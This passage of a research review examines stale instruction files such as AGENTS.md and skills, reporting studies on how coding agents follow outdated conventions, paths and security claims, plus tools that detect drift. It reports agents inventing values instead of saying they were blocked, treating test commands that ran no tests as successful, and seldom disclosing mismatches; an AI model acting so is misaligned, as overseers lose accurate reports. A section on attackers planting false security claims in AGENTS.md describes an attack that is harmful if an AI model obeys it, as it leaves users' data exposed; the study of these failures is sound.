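Across both agents, the share of choices matching the code rose from 4.2% without the sentence to 91.4% with it, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Runs with the sentence also took slightly less time and used slightly fewer tool calls.

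The sentence contains instructions to follow the code and to report inconsistencies. Xu and Wu did not test these instructions separately, so looking for inconsistencies may have contributed to the change in the agents' choices. It almost certainly explains why Codex CLI began to report conflicts.

### How far the 40 projects resemble ordinary work

The conflicts in these projects were unusually clear because an agent could read a whole project quickly and find the same convention in every module. In a large project, an agent would open only a few files, and in one halfway through a migration, it might find both conventions. The precedence sentence gives less guidance when the existing code is inconsistent.

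The instruction files were also wrong about every convention the feature involved. An agent might be more suspicious of a file with that many errors than of one with a single stale line, so the 90.1% could be too low for ordinary files. It could also be too high if agents pay less attention to one line in a long file that covers many subjects.

Each run was a single task with nobody available to answer questions. A developer who read Claude Code's report could correct the file and ask the agent to redo the work, but in these runs the new code kept the stale convention. Xu and Wu also did not follow projects through several tasks, so they did not measure what happens when one agent's code that follows the stale convention becomes an example for the next agent.

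The 90.1% measures how often agents followed the file over the code, which counted as a mistake only because the researchers always defined the file as outdated and the code as correct. If the same lines had been target rules, following them would have been correct.

### An earlier test of written standards

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, published in August 2026, had already found that agents follow written rules over contradicting code. Its main subject is *coherence debt*, the number of facts an edit depends on that are neither in the model's input nor in what it learned during training:

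`coherence debt = |needed facts \ (facts in the input ∪ facts from training)|`

The backslash means "except for", and the vertical bars mean the number of items left. Suppose an agent is adding the customer-address page to the web shop. It needs to know where the request handlers are, how the shop logs messages, and that a page registered before the permission check is open to anyone. If it has read the handlers and the logging module but has not seen the order in which pages are registered, its coherence debt is one.

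The researchers tested this idea by removing facts. They built tasks with eight groups of files. Each group depended on a number stored in one place and had four tests. For each number the researchers withheld, the median run failed exactly four more tests. Agents often made up a value instead of reporting that they could not continue. When all eight numbers were missing, Claude Opus reported being blocked in all eight of its runs, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI did so in none of its eight.

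Coherence debt covers missing facts, but drift can leave an agent with two versions of the same fact. An agent that has read both the stale line 6 and the code that registers the order download before the permission check has zero debt for that fact, yet it can still make the wrong choice.

The researchers ran 39 trials in which the agent had access to both an instruction file and existing code, and the two disagreed. The file, STYLE.md, stated ten rules, and existing modules broke either four or all ten of them. The conflicts included how to round money, read fields from incoming data and name functions. A script revealed the tasks one at a time, so the agent could not read them all at the start and write one template for every answer.

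In all 39 trials, agents followed STYLE.md on every decision where it disagreed with the code. The trials covered three models in one harness and another agent in a second. In some trials, STYLE.md described good practice and the code did not, so agents might have followed the file just because its rules were sensible. In other trials, the code followed good practice and STYLE.md did not, and agents still followed the file. For instance, they calculated money with floating-point numbers, although existing code used whole cents.

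That result also shows that agents do not always protect money calculations from a bad rule, which limits what we can conclude from Claude Code's handling of them in Xu and Wu's projects.

A further experiment measured the cost of a bad standard. The researchers ran ten trials in each of three conditions and scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent chose the better practice:

| What the agent had | Better practice chosen |
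|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that used the better practice | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

Agents did worse with a bad standard than with none, but good code alone didn't guide them well. Deleting the standard would have recovered only a third of the decisions, while correcting it would have recovered all of them. In Xu and Wu's projects, agents given the precedence sentence, an instruction to follow the code, matched the code in 91.4% of choices. Agents may be able to infer conventions from code but often fail to do so unless asked. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and conventions.

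The trials also offer some evidence about why agents follow the file. Harnesses do not load STYLE.md by default, so agents presumably read it as tool output, just as they read the code. If so, agents can follow a rule over the code even when the rule doesn't arrive in a user message, which is consistent with the idea that explicit wording matters. But at least some of the tasks included an instruction to reread the standard, which could have given it authority. The researchers say their trials cannot separate the effect of authority from the effects of the text's form or the reading order.

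### Stale paths in three real repositories

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* tested whether agents notice and recover from stale paths, using three lines from real projects that had been true until someone moved the code:

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, AGENTS.md gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed.
- In aghub, a Rust project, the steps for adding a component named an old folder.
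- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file gave the old location of some code.

The researchers planted small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Code, running Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. For each of 22 bugs, they compared the stale line with a corrected line and with no line. This gave 732 runs.

| Line | Used the old path, stale line | Used it, line deleted | Used it, line corrected |
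|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow test command | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| aghub procedure | 55 of 80 runs | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| cog location | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The tasks explain much of this variation. Every bug fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so agents needed the test command. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report named only the general area, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the cog tasks required the file that had moved, so the cog result shows that agents can ignore an irrelevant stale line, but not that stale locations are harmless.

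Agents fixed almost every bug whatever the line contained, but the stale test command still weakened their checks. It should have produced an obvious error, but agents sent its output through `tail` or `head`, which show only part of a text. Those commands succeeded, so the harness reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, which never happened with the corrected command.

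Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. With the command deleted, it again used about 7.8 because it had to work out how to run the tests. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and they found no clear difference in effort for Haiku or in the other two projects.

Agents reached the right tests or folder in 130 of the 133 runs in which they had used an old path, but only 21 final replies mentioned the mismatch. No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested a correction, which leaves the outdated line for the next agent. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the mismatch in 17 of 71 such runs, although it named the conflict in nearly every run in Xu and Wu's projects. Once an agent has found the right folder, nothing in its finished code conflicts with the file, so it may see less reason to mention the problem.

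### Whether models notice conflicts

An agent might follow a false statement because it misses the conflict, or because it notices the conflict but trusts the wrong source. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) studied both noticing and choosing by asking models to judge conflicts without writing any code.

The experiment used 456 methods (named blocks of code) from 25 real Java systems. Each method had a comment in Javadoc, Java's standard format for describing what a method does. The researchers planted faults in the comment, the code or both. Seven models, prompted not to favour either source by default, then reported any conflict between the comment and the code and ranked the two by reliability.

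Models sometimes reported conflicts in unaltered methods, with false-alarm rates from 6% to 39%. Ulfat and colleagues therefore measured how far each model's detection rate rose above its own false-alarm rate:

| Where the fault was | Rise in detection across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Javadoc comment | 54.8 to 76.5 points |
| Code | 14.0 to 42.5 points |

Noticing a fault in the code also rarely led models to trust the code less. The researchers scored the reliability rankings from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model consistently ranked the faulty source lower and 0 means no relationship. No model scored above 0.10 for faulty code. For faulty comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.33 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.30.

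These results are consistent with Claude Code's reports of stale conventions, because an outdated line is a fault in the documentation, the kind models detect best. A plausible statement that the code does not fulfill is harder to detect. Line 6 of the shop's file, "Middleware checks the user's permissions on every request", sounds right, and the exception is visible only in the order of registration in the code.

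The gap between comments and code may partly reflect how visible the planted faults were. A false sentence can be easier to spot than a changed condition inside a method, even if the researchers assigned both the same severity. The models also judged single methods and could not run anything, whereas a coding agent can run the code to check a suspected fault.

### Files that change after the agent reads them

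Text in the model's input can also go stale during a session. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that reads a shop's configuration, which sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on its old copy and says that shipping is not free.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions whose answers depended on several text documents. They planted a false sentence in a document, waited for the agent to read it, and immediately restored the true sentence. The agent could have found the correct answer by reading the document again. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly with different kinds of help:

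| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A tool showing the old and new text | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Automatic repair of the old copy | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when there was no false sentence, so the questions were not too hard. The instruction hierarchy cannot explain the errors either, since the old and new text would both reach the model as tool output. The agents made the errors because nothing indicated that the text they had read was false.

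A notice helped mainly when it made the agent reread a file. After receiving one, GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file, but in only 6 of the other 22. The automatic repair came from Concord, a program that records where each piece of tool output came from. When the source changes, Concord either updates the copy in the model's input or removes it and makes the agent reread the source. Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the tool that showed both versions.

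The tasks were questions about text that required no coding, and the agents could not run commands or tests. The prototype also detects only changes made through one editing tool, and it does not revise plans or summaries that the agent based on the old text. Liu and colleagues did not test instruction files, but Claude Code likewise keeps its loaded copy of CLAUDE.md when the file changes during a session.

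### Why contradictions in skills often cause no failure

In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for a seemingly different conclusion, that the number of contradictions in skills is a poor guide to how often agents fail. Skills are folders of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent opens for a particular type of task. About two thirds of the 575 skills in the study contained a contradiction, such as instructions that described something the script did not do.

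To test this, they built 49 tasks, each designed to lead the agent to one contradiction. Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, with the original skill and with a repaired version. A program scored the share of checks that the result passed:

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
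| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

The researchers then paired each run on an original skill with one on the repaired version, which gave 441 pairs. In 97 pairs, or 22%, the contradiction led the agent to a failure that the repair prevented. In 155, or 35%, the agent encountered the contradiction but still passed the relevant checks. DeepSeek recovered in this way in 82 of its 147 pairs, twice as often as Haiku.

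This figure is not directly comparable to Xu and Wu's finding that 90.1% of choices in their projects followed the stale file. Fan and colleagues counted failed checks, while Xu and Wu counted choices of convention, and code with the wrong convention usually passed its tests. Without the precedence sentence, only 17 of Xu and Wu's 160 runs (about 11%) failed a test. By that measure, the contradictions in skills did more harm than the stale conventions.

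The tasks also differed in how easily agents could recover. Fan and colleagues asked for a particular result, so an agent could see that a script had not produced it and try something else. Xu and Wu asked for features that would work equally well with either convention, so an agent that followed the stale file saw nothing go wrong.

The two studies also often differed in which source was correct. When instructions and a script disagreed, Fan and colleagues usually repaired the script to match the instructions, so an agent could recover by trusting the instructions and writing the missing part itself. Some of these recoveries may reflect the same preference for written instructions that caused mistakes in Xu and Wu's projects.

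A similar difference explains why a flawed skill was better than none, while a bad standard in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* was worse. Each skill task targeted one contradiction in an otherwise useful skill, whereas the bad standard was wrong on every scored decision.

False promises about the code's behavior caused 41 of the 97 failures that a repair prevented, more than any other type of mismatch. Haiku relied on such promises and failed in half of its runs with them, and DeepSeek did so in 22%. Line 6 of the shop's file is one such promise.

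These rates do not apply directly to everyday use, because the tasks were designed to steer agents towards the contradictions. Chance also affects the classification. If an agent happens to fail with the original skill and pass with the repaired one, the repair can appear to have helped. In 28 of the 103 pairs where both runs failed a relevant check, the repaired skill did worse.

Differences between the tasks can explain most of the apparent clash, but nobody has confirmed this by running the same agents on both sets of tasks. Such a study could record which source an agent followed as well as whether its code passed. It could also include some conflicts where the code is right and some where the instructions are right.

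## Reports from working projects and the case of security statements

Commit histories and developers' accounts describe errors that arose during ordinary work, rather than false lines that researchers chose for an experiment. They confirm that instruction files go stale even in large, active projects, but they rarely record what an agent did before someone corrected the file.

### Dated cases in Supabase and Codex

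Xu and Wu measured how long instruction files stayed out of date in three cases from 2026, counting from the change in the code to the commit that corrected the file. The cases come from the public repositories of Codex and Supabase, a company that offers hosted databases. Xu and Wu describe two of the cases in detail.

Supabase builds its web dashboard, Studio, with the React interface library. A Supabase skill file contained a note that Studio uses React 18 and that agents should skip React 19 patterns. The note stayed in the file for 13 days after the team moved Studio to React 19.

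The note came from Supabase's *chore(studio): migrate cursor rules to claude skills + add CLAUDE.md*, a pull request that regrouped about 21 rule files for the Cursor editor into skills for Claude Code. The note made a local exception to general React advice. Once Studio moved to React 19, the general advice applied and the exception conflicted with it.

The same pull request created a 38-line CLAUDE.md that also listed React 18 for Studio, so the team had to maintain the same fact in two files. The pull request's description suggested checking that Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and refers to the right skills, but those checks would pass even if the file's statements were false.

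The stale note probably did little damage. According to Supabase's *vercel-composition-patterns*, the skill is for tasks such as simplifying components with many on/off settings, so an agent fixing a database query would have no reason to open it. React 19 still runs most code written for React 18, so an agent that obeyed the note would probably have written working components in an older style.

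In the Codex case, for 24 days AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted. Xu and Wu don't report whether any agent ignored the instruction or recreated the document. OpenAI develops both Codex and the models it runs on, so even a team that knows this format well can leave a stale instruction in place.

In all three cases, the maintainers changed the file to match the code, which suggests that the lines were descriptions and not target rules. The public history of Supabase's repository contains further examples, though not all of them are confirmed drift:

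| Statement in the file | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A testing skill refers to an AGENTS.md file | The reference was broken | Removed when the team reorganised its skills |
| CLAUDE.md: the repository uses pnpm 10 | The team moved to pnpm 11 on 20 July 2026 | Stale unless someone updated the line by then |
| CLAUDE.md: Studio uses Next.js | In June 2026 the team began preparing a move to another framework | Still true at that stage |

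The last two rows compare Supabase's CLAUDE.md with its commit log. An outdated version number for pnpm, which installs a project's packages, might have no effect, because commands such as `pnpm install` work in both versions. The same update raised the minimum version of Node, which runs the project's tools, from 22 to 22.13. A developer with Node 22.5 would meet the requirement in the original CLAUDE.md but not the new one.

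The move away from Next.js is harder to handle because no single commit makes the line false. The first of six planned pull requests added the new build system but kept Next.js as the default. During such a migration, the team has to decide when the old description stops being useful, and an agent may need to know about both frameworks.

Not every correction to an instruction file is evidence of drift, and counting them all as drift would overstate the problem. OpenAI (2025) removed a rule from Codex's AGENTS.md that banned unsigned integers, a number type that cannot be negative. According to the commit message, the ban made code needlessly complicated where values are naturally never negative. The rule was too broad, but no change in the code had made it false.

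The durations of 13 and 24 days could understate how long lines stay wrong, because Xu and Wu measured only lines that someone had corrected. Ghimire and Damian found that the stale path claims still unfixed at the end of their study had already been wrong for a median of 59 days.

Case reports like these also don't show how common stale files are. The three in these two repositories could be three of ten or three of hundreds, and both projects are unusually active. To measure the harm from stale lines, someone would have to find the agent sessions that loaded each one and check what the agents wrote.

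### What developers say breaks first

Developers who use coding agents most often mention commands and paths. A reply in *How are people handling context across different AI coding tools?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, ranks five problems from experience:

1. Commands and paths change, for example when someone renames a script or switches from pnpm to another package manager.
2. People update the code and forget AGENTS.md.
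3. Facts that an agent has saved from earlier sessions become wrong, such as "we use Jest" after the project has moved to the testing tool Vitest.
4. A team changes a rule for one coding tool but not for another.
5. Agents fail to load the right instructions.

The ranking isn't based on counts, and its first two items overlap, since an old command in AGENTS.md belongs to both. The ranking may also reflect which outdated statements people notice. An obsolete command produces an error that a developer watching the session can see, but an outdated convention doesn't. Commands and paths could therefore top the list even if other statements were wrong just as often.

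Ghimire and Damian's results give some reason to suspect this, since they found that dependency rules were wrong far more often than paths. A broken dependency rule usually causes no error message, so a developer may never trace the problem to the instruction file.

In *Your Repo Has New Contributors (Whether You Like It or Not)*, Streed describes the problem as a maintainer of Prefect, a tool for running data workflows. The Prefect team kept receiving AI-written pull requests that worked but ignored the project's recent history. An agent might use a pattern the team had abandoned three months earlier, or import a module the team was phasing out. The team added AGENTS.md files throughout the repository to supply that history.

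The files helped until they went stale too. An agent would then follow the old guidance and produce what Streed calls "a confidently wrong PR", which a maintainer would spend time reviewing. The team eventually built a tool to detect such drift. Streed gives no figures for how many pull requests this affected or how much time reviewers lost.

Streed considers stale instruction files worse than stale documentation for people because an agent "won't push back". In Xu and Wu's experiment, that description fits Codex CLI better than Claude Code, which nearly always reported the conflict. A maintainer using Claude Code may therefore get a warning, but only after it has written the code.

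### Reviewers and newcomers

People also read these files. A developer who joins Supabase could learn the repository's main folders, commands and conventions from CLAUDE.md in a few minutes. Streed points out that human contributors can ask a colleague when documentation is wrong, but they will ask only if something seems odd. They would notice a missing folder at once but may not question a plausible, incorrect sentence about how the system works.

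Whether a reviewer catches an error caused by a stale line depends on where the reviewer's knowledge comes from. Suppose an agent follows line 3 of the web shop's file and writes log messages with `console.log`. A reviewer who knows about the new logging module will ask for a change. Another reviewer may check the code against AGENTS.md, find that it complies, and approve it. In the second case, the agent and the reviewer have both relied on the same stale line, so the review adds little protection.

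Xu and Wu note that the mistake recurs for every agent and team member until someone corrects the instruction file. A reviewer who replaces `console.log` in one pull request but leaves line 3 of that file unchanged will probably have to make the same change again.

### Outdated comments and later bugs

Research on code comments provides older evidence about text that no longer matches the code. Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) studied eight Apache Software Foundation Java projects in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*. They used a standard algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, then sampled those commits and a similar number of others.

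The researchers compared each sampled commit with every commit from the previous seven days and picked out the methods that differed. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the comment above each method matched the code in the sampled commit. Each comparison of a method produced one record:

| Did the comment match the code? | Records from bug-introducing commits | Records from other commits |
|---|---|---|
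| No | 5,067 | 3,313 |
| Yes | 34,183 | 33,962 |

The odds ratio compares the two rows:

`(5,067 / 3,313) ÷ (34,183 / 33,962) ≈ 1.52`

Bug-introducing commits accounted for 60% of the records with an outdated comment and 50% of the others. Both shares are high because the researchers deliberately sampled so many bug-introducing commits. The paper also gives a different set of totals for the same seven days, which would make the odds ratio about 1.42.

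The association was weaker over a longer period. With a 14-day window the odds ratio fell to 1.14, and for the earlier of the two weeks alone it was 0.95, or almost no association. Odds ratios for individual projects ranged from 0.72 to 2.68 in the seven-day analysis, with one of the eight projects below 1. In the 14-day analysis, three were below 1.

Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that outdated comments contribute to bugs, mostly soon after they become outdated. Their design cannot establish this, because they judged the comment as it stood in the same commit that introduced the bug. A developer in a hurry could introduce a bug while changing a method and forget to update the comment in the same edit. The outdated comment and the bug would then appear together even though the comment had misled nobody. One commit could also supply many records, so there are fewer independent observations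 than records.

An earlier study by Tan and colleagues, summarised by Radmanesh and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It found 60 conflicts between comments and code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, mainly about locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The code was wrong in 33 of these conflicts and the comment in the other 27. Two outdated comments in Mozilla had already led to new bugs in later versions. Outdated text can therefore mislead programmers, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

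It is uncertain how far these findings apply to instruction files. A comment sits directly above the method it describes, so a reader can compare the two. AGENTS.md is a separate file and often describes the whole project, so its errors may be harder to spot.

### A permission check that no longer covers every page

Line 6 of the web shop's file reads "Middleware checks the user's permissions on every request". It was true until a developer registered the order download before the permission check. An agent then adds the customer-address page beside it:

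```
app.use(parseBody);
app.get("/export/orders", exportOrders);
app.get("/export/addresses", exportAddresses);  // new
app.use(compressResponses);
app.use(logRequest);
app.use(setLanguage);
app.use(checkPermissions);
app.use("/orders", orderRoutes);
```

The framework processes these lines in order, so it answers a request for `/export/addresses` before `checkPermissions` can run. The agent left a check out of `exportAddresses` because it relied on line 6.

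The reviewer sees a new handler without a permission check and would normally question this, but line 6 seems to explain it. The order of registration would reveal the mistake, but a code review usually shows only three unchanged lines on either side of a change. Here, those are the lines for compression, logging and language, and the permission check is on the fourth line, out of view.

A reviewer who tries to verify line 6 could still miss the problem. Suppose the shop had 40 pages before the agent's change, and only the order download bypassed the check. A reviewer who tested five pages at random would have an 87.5% chance of missing it. Like a dependency rule, line 6 covers every case, so one exception makes it false even though most of the code still follows it.

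The tests may even make the mistake harder to correct. The existing test for the order download passes only if a request without a user account succeeds. If the agent copies this test for the new page, the copy passes. If someone later fixes the page to require permission, the copied test will fail, and the next agent could conclude that the fix was wrong.

A test can catch the error only if it requests the addresses as someone without permission and expects a refusal. A developer who believes line 6 has little reason to write that test, since the permission tests for older pages already cover the middleware. Ordinary use won't reveal the problem either, because staff who are allowed to download addresses get what they expect.

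### Which stale security statements are dangerous

An outdated security statement does not always create a vulnerability. Supabase provides a skill with a security checklist for projects that use its databases. According to Supabase, one item warns that database views (saved queries) bypass the rules on who may read which rows unless the developer changes a setting. If a future version made views safe by default, the warning would be outdated, but an agent that followed it would only add an unnecessary setting.

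Line 6 has the opposite effect because it states that a protection exists. When such a statement becomes false, the agent leaves out a protection the project needs. The same goes for claims that a library removes dangerous characters from user input, or that outsiders cannot reach an internal service. Teams therefore have more reason to worry about stale assurances than about stale warnings.

A stale prohibition can be harmless or dangerous. Another item in Supabase's checklist forbids using `user_metadata` to decide what a user may do, because users can edit it, and recommends `app_metadata` instead. If only the prohibition became unnecessary, following it would be harmless. But if users became able to edit `app_metadata`, the recommendation would lead agents to trust data that an attacker could change.

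Supabase first kept its security guidance in separate reference files, but agents sometimes skipped them, so it moved the most important items into the text that loads with the skill. This makes agents more likely to see a correct warning, but also more likely to see any assurance placed there that has since become false.

Threat models carry a similar risk. A threat model sets out what a system must protect, who might attack it, and which defences it relies on. If the shop's threat model listed the permission check as protecting all customer data, the commit that exposed the order download would make that entry false too. A security reviewer who used the document to decide where to look might skip the download pages.

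The studies that counted how many instruction files discuss security did not verify whether the statements were true. The other studies of drift discussed so far did not measure how often security statements in instruction files or threat models are outdated, or how often agents leave out a check because of an outdated statement.

The closest measurements come from Ghimire and Damian, who studied dependency rules, which concern imports, and from Fan and colleagues, who studied skills that incorrectly describe what code does. Both sets of results make the web-shop scenario plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

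### Accidental drift and malicious edits

Line 6 could also be false on purpose. An attacker who can change AGENTS.md might add a false claim that the middleware checks permissions, hoping that agents will leave out their own checks. The resulting code could look exactly like code written from a stale line.

An attacker has to edit the instruction file, so the false sentence appears in a commit that someone can review, trace and reverse. With accidental drift, the sentence may have been correct for years before a change to the code made it false. Requiring a security specialist to approve every edit to AGENTS.md would not have caught the shop's problem, because the commit that exposed the order download did not touch that file.

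## Checking an instruction file against the code

Finding a line that became false without being edited requires comparing the instruction file with the code. A program can easily check whether a named folder exists, but line 6 of the web shop's file, on permissions, needs a different kind of check.

### Whether a name still exists

DOCER, the checker behind Treude and Baltes's figures, flags names that were in an earlier snapshot of the source code but are missing from the latest one. Tan, Wagner and Treude built it for READMEs and wikis and describe it in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022). It uses search patterns to pick out text that looks like code, such as `ArrayList<String>` or anything between backticks, then searches both snapshots for each name. When it checks instruction files, it leaves READMEs and the instruction files themselves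 out of the search, since they would otherwise match their own text.

The shop's code contained `console.log` when the instruction file was new but no longer did after the commit that introduced the logging module, so DOCER would flag line 3. But DOCER accepts any match, so a single `console.log` left in a build script would keep it from flagging the line.

Treude and Baltes used the instruction file's first commit as the first snapshot, so they could miss names added to the file later. The original DOCER uses the document's most recent update, so it can miss names that were removed from the code before that update. Suppose a developer corrects a typo in AGENTS.md a week after the logging change. Both snapshots now come after the change, so `console.log` is in neither and DOCER discards it.

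Tan, Wagner and Treude also describe a version that searches the project's whole history. It flags a name that is no longer in the code but was there at some point while the document mentioned it. This closes both gaps, but it cannot flag a name that was wrong from the start.

Ignoring those names has a benefit, because many of them are false alarms. The path claims that Ghimire and Damian checked show the trade-off:

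| Paths to flag | Flags | Estimated real errors | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missing paths | 2,182 | 920 | 42% |
| Only paths that existed when the claim was written | 445 | 417 | 94% |

The second policy produces a fifth as many flags, and nearly all of them are correct, but it misses more than half of the real errors. DOCER follows a similar policy, but its precision was only 64%, partly because its patterns also match ordinary words.

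*Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) turns DOCER into a check that runs on every pull request. For example, if a developer deletes the functions `subtract` and `divide` but the README still lists them, the tool posts a comment with both names before anyone merges the change. Developers can add false alarms to a list of names to ignore.

Some warnings need a person's judgment. In Google's clif project, a build option had disappeared from the source code, but the developer kept it in the documentation because people with several versions of Python still needed it. The tool checks only READMEs and wikis, but Treude and Baltes's procedure for instruction files requires little more than Git's search command and can run in continuous integration, the automatic builds and tests that many projects run on each proposed change.

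### Finding what replaced a missing name

A flag alone leaves the developer to work out what to write instead. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both detecting and repairing outdated comments in the Linux kernel, whose source contains 2.27 million comments. The paper's program, ReCite, looks for function names followed by parentheses and checks whether the code still has a matching function.

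If it doesn't, ReCite finds the commit that first added the name to the comment. A language model identifies the function the author meant, since several may share a name. ReCite then follows that function forward through the project's history, and the model reads each relevant commit to see whether developers renamed, split or deleted it. Finally, the model suggests a new comment based on that history and the current code.

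| Stage | Mentions of functions |
|---|---|
| Found in comments | 83,241 |
| No matching function in the current code | 8,258 |
| A matching function existed when someone wrote the mention | 1,081 |
| Traced through the history and given a suggested repair | 869 |

Reviewers examined 200 of the 869 suggestions and found 178 useful, although only 85 were ready to apply as written. Most of the 22 they did not find useful concerned text that needed no repair, such as an old change log. The researchers sent 75 patches, some written by hand, to the kernel's maintainers, who had accepted 50 by the time the paper appeared.

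The model relied heavily on the history to make the repairs. In 71 cases, the right repair was to substitute the function's new name. Without the history, the model reproduced only nine of those repairs. A rule that chose the surviving function with the most similar name found 44 of them.

Some stale comments pointed to problems in the code itself. One explained an early exit by referring to a function that developers had deleted in 2010. The exit could no longer happen, so the researchers submitted a patch that removed both the comment and the dead code. Automatically deleting the comment would have removed a clue to the dead code.

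ReCite does not repair the 7,177 mentions that had no matching function even when they were written. In a sample of 400, most were abbreviations, general concepts or functions from outside the kernel, which are not errors, but 65 were misspellings or names that were already obsolete. If the sample is representative, about 1,170 of these mentions were wrong from the start, compared with about 770 real errors among the 869 that ReCite flagged. As with paths in instruction files, a tool that looks only for names that have disappeared from the code would miss more than half of the errors.

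### Whether commands run and rules hold

A name search can confirm that a script called `test` exists, but not that it works. Running the command in continuous integration tests this directly. Many projects already run their tests there, but they use a separate copy of the command, stored in a workflow file. That copy can keep working after the one in AGENTS.md has broken, so the check has to read the command from AGENTS.md.

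The check also can't rely only on the command reporting success. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, agents sometimes saw a successful result although no tests had run, so a better check would require a minimum number of tests to run. Some commands, such as one that deploys the shop or deletes a database, are too risky to run just to verify the documentation.

None of the studies discussed here measured how many errors such a check would find. Treude and Baltes list existing checkers for installation instructions and dependency versions as candidates for instruction files, but have not tried them. Such a checker might catch a line that gives an outdated version of Node.

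Ghimire and Damian's import checker gives a rough idea of how accurately dependency rules can be checked. About 65% of the rules it flagged as already broken when written really were, and most of the false alarms came from translating the sentence into a testable form. Translation mistakes were rare among rules that held, with two in a sample of 80. That makes sense, because a translation that bans too much will often produce a violation. A flag is therefore a reason to reread the translation before changing any code.

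The translation is also hard to automate with simple patterns. When Ghimire and Damian tried a stricter keyword search, only 28% of the sentences it found were dependency rules, and it missed a fifth of the sentences behind the rules they tested. A team with a few rules can avoid this problem by writing each rule's structured form once, by hand, beside the sentence.

Checkers miss some dependencies even when the translation is correct. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. Code can therefore pass a check and still contain a violation.

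### Turning a whole file into checks

ContextCov, a program by Sharma, automates this translation for many kinds of instruction. It first splits the file by its headings, because a line's meaning can depend on where it stands. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies to backend tests, not to the whole project. A language model rewrites each line as a self-contained instruction and sorts it into one of four groups:

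| Kind of instruction | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|
| Which commands to use | Intercepts commands before they run and blocks forbidden ones |
| How to write code | Searches the parsed code for forbidden patterns |
| How parts of the system may connect | Examines a graph of imports |
| Design principles that need judgment | Asks a language model, which can only warn |

For the first three groups, a coding agent writes a small Python program for each instruction, and developers can read and edit the program. If someone edits one section of the instruction file, ContextCov regenerates only that section's checks.

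Sharma tested ContextCov on 12 Python projects, generating an AGENTS.md for each from its contributor guides and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, which reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human review of a random sample of 384 reports found 82.8% correct. Sharma does not report how many violations the checks missed.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly, which accounts for some false alarms. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on the package managers npm, yarn and bun throughout the project. Sharma prefers this to missing violations, and argues that a false alarm shows the instruction file's author where the wording is unclear. ContextCov can block a forbidden command but does not test whether a recommended one works, so its command checks can miss drift.

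In another experiment, an agent attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks with AGENTS.md in its input. With feedback from ContextCov, 88.3% of its final changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% without feedback. This comparison favours ContextCov, because violations were identified using its own checks. On the benchmark's tests, which are a more independent measure, the agent solved 57.3% of tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without it.

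Those results concern agents that disobey correct files. Running the checks on existing code is more useful for finding drift. If ContextCov turned line 3 into a rule that production code must log with `console.log`, the check would flag every call to the new logging module after the shop's commit. When nearly all the code breaks a rule, someone should ask whether the rule is out of date. Sharma suggests running such "instruction tests" before merging any change to an instruction file.

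During a session, the same check could increase a stale line's influence on the agent. An agent that correctly used the logging module would get an error with the instruction to use `console.log`. Sharma argues that blocking an action prompts someone to correct either the action or the instruction. But in Xu and Wu's experiment, agents followed stale conventions in about nine of ten choices without any enforcement. An agent that follows the stale line never triggers the check, so nobody is prompted to correct either one.

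### Whether the code behaves as described

Many descriptions are false even though everything they name exists. The Java library commons-lang has a method, `startsWithAny`, that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation described the check as case-insensitive, but it was case-sensitive. Every name in the description was correct, and the comparison happened in another method, so the error would show up when running `startsWithAny` but not when reading its code.

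*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automates that approach for the documentation of individual methods. A language model lists the behaviour described in the documentation and writes tests for it. For `startsWithAny`, one test might check that "HELLO World!" starts with "hell". If the existing code passes every test, CASCADE reports nothing.

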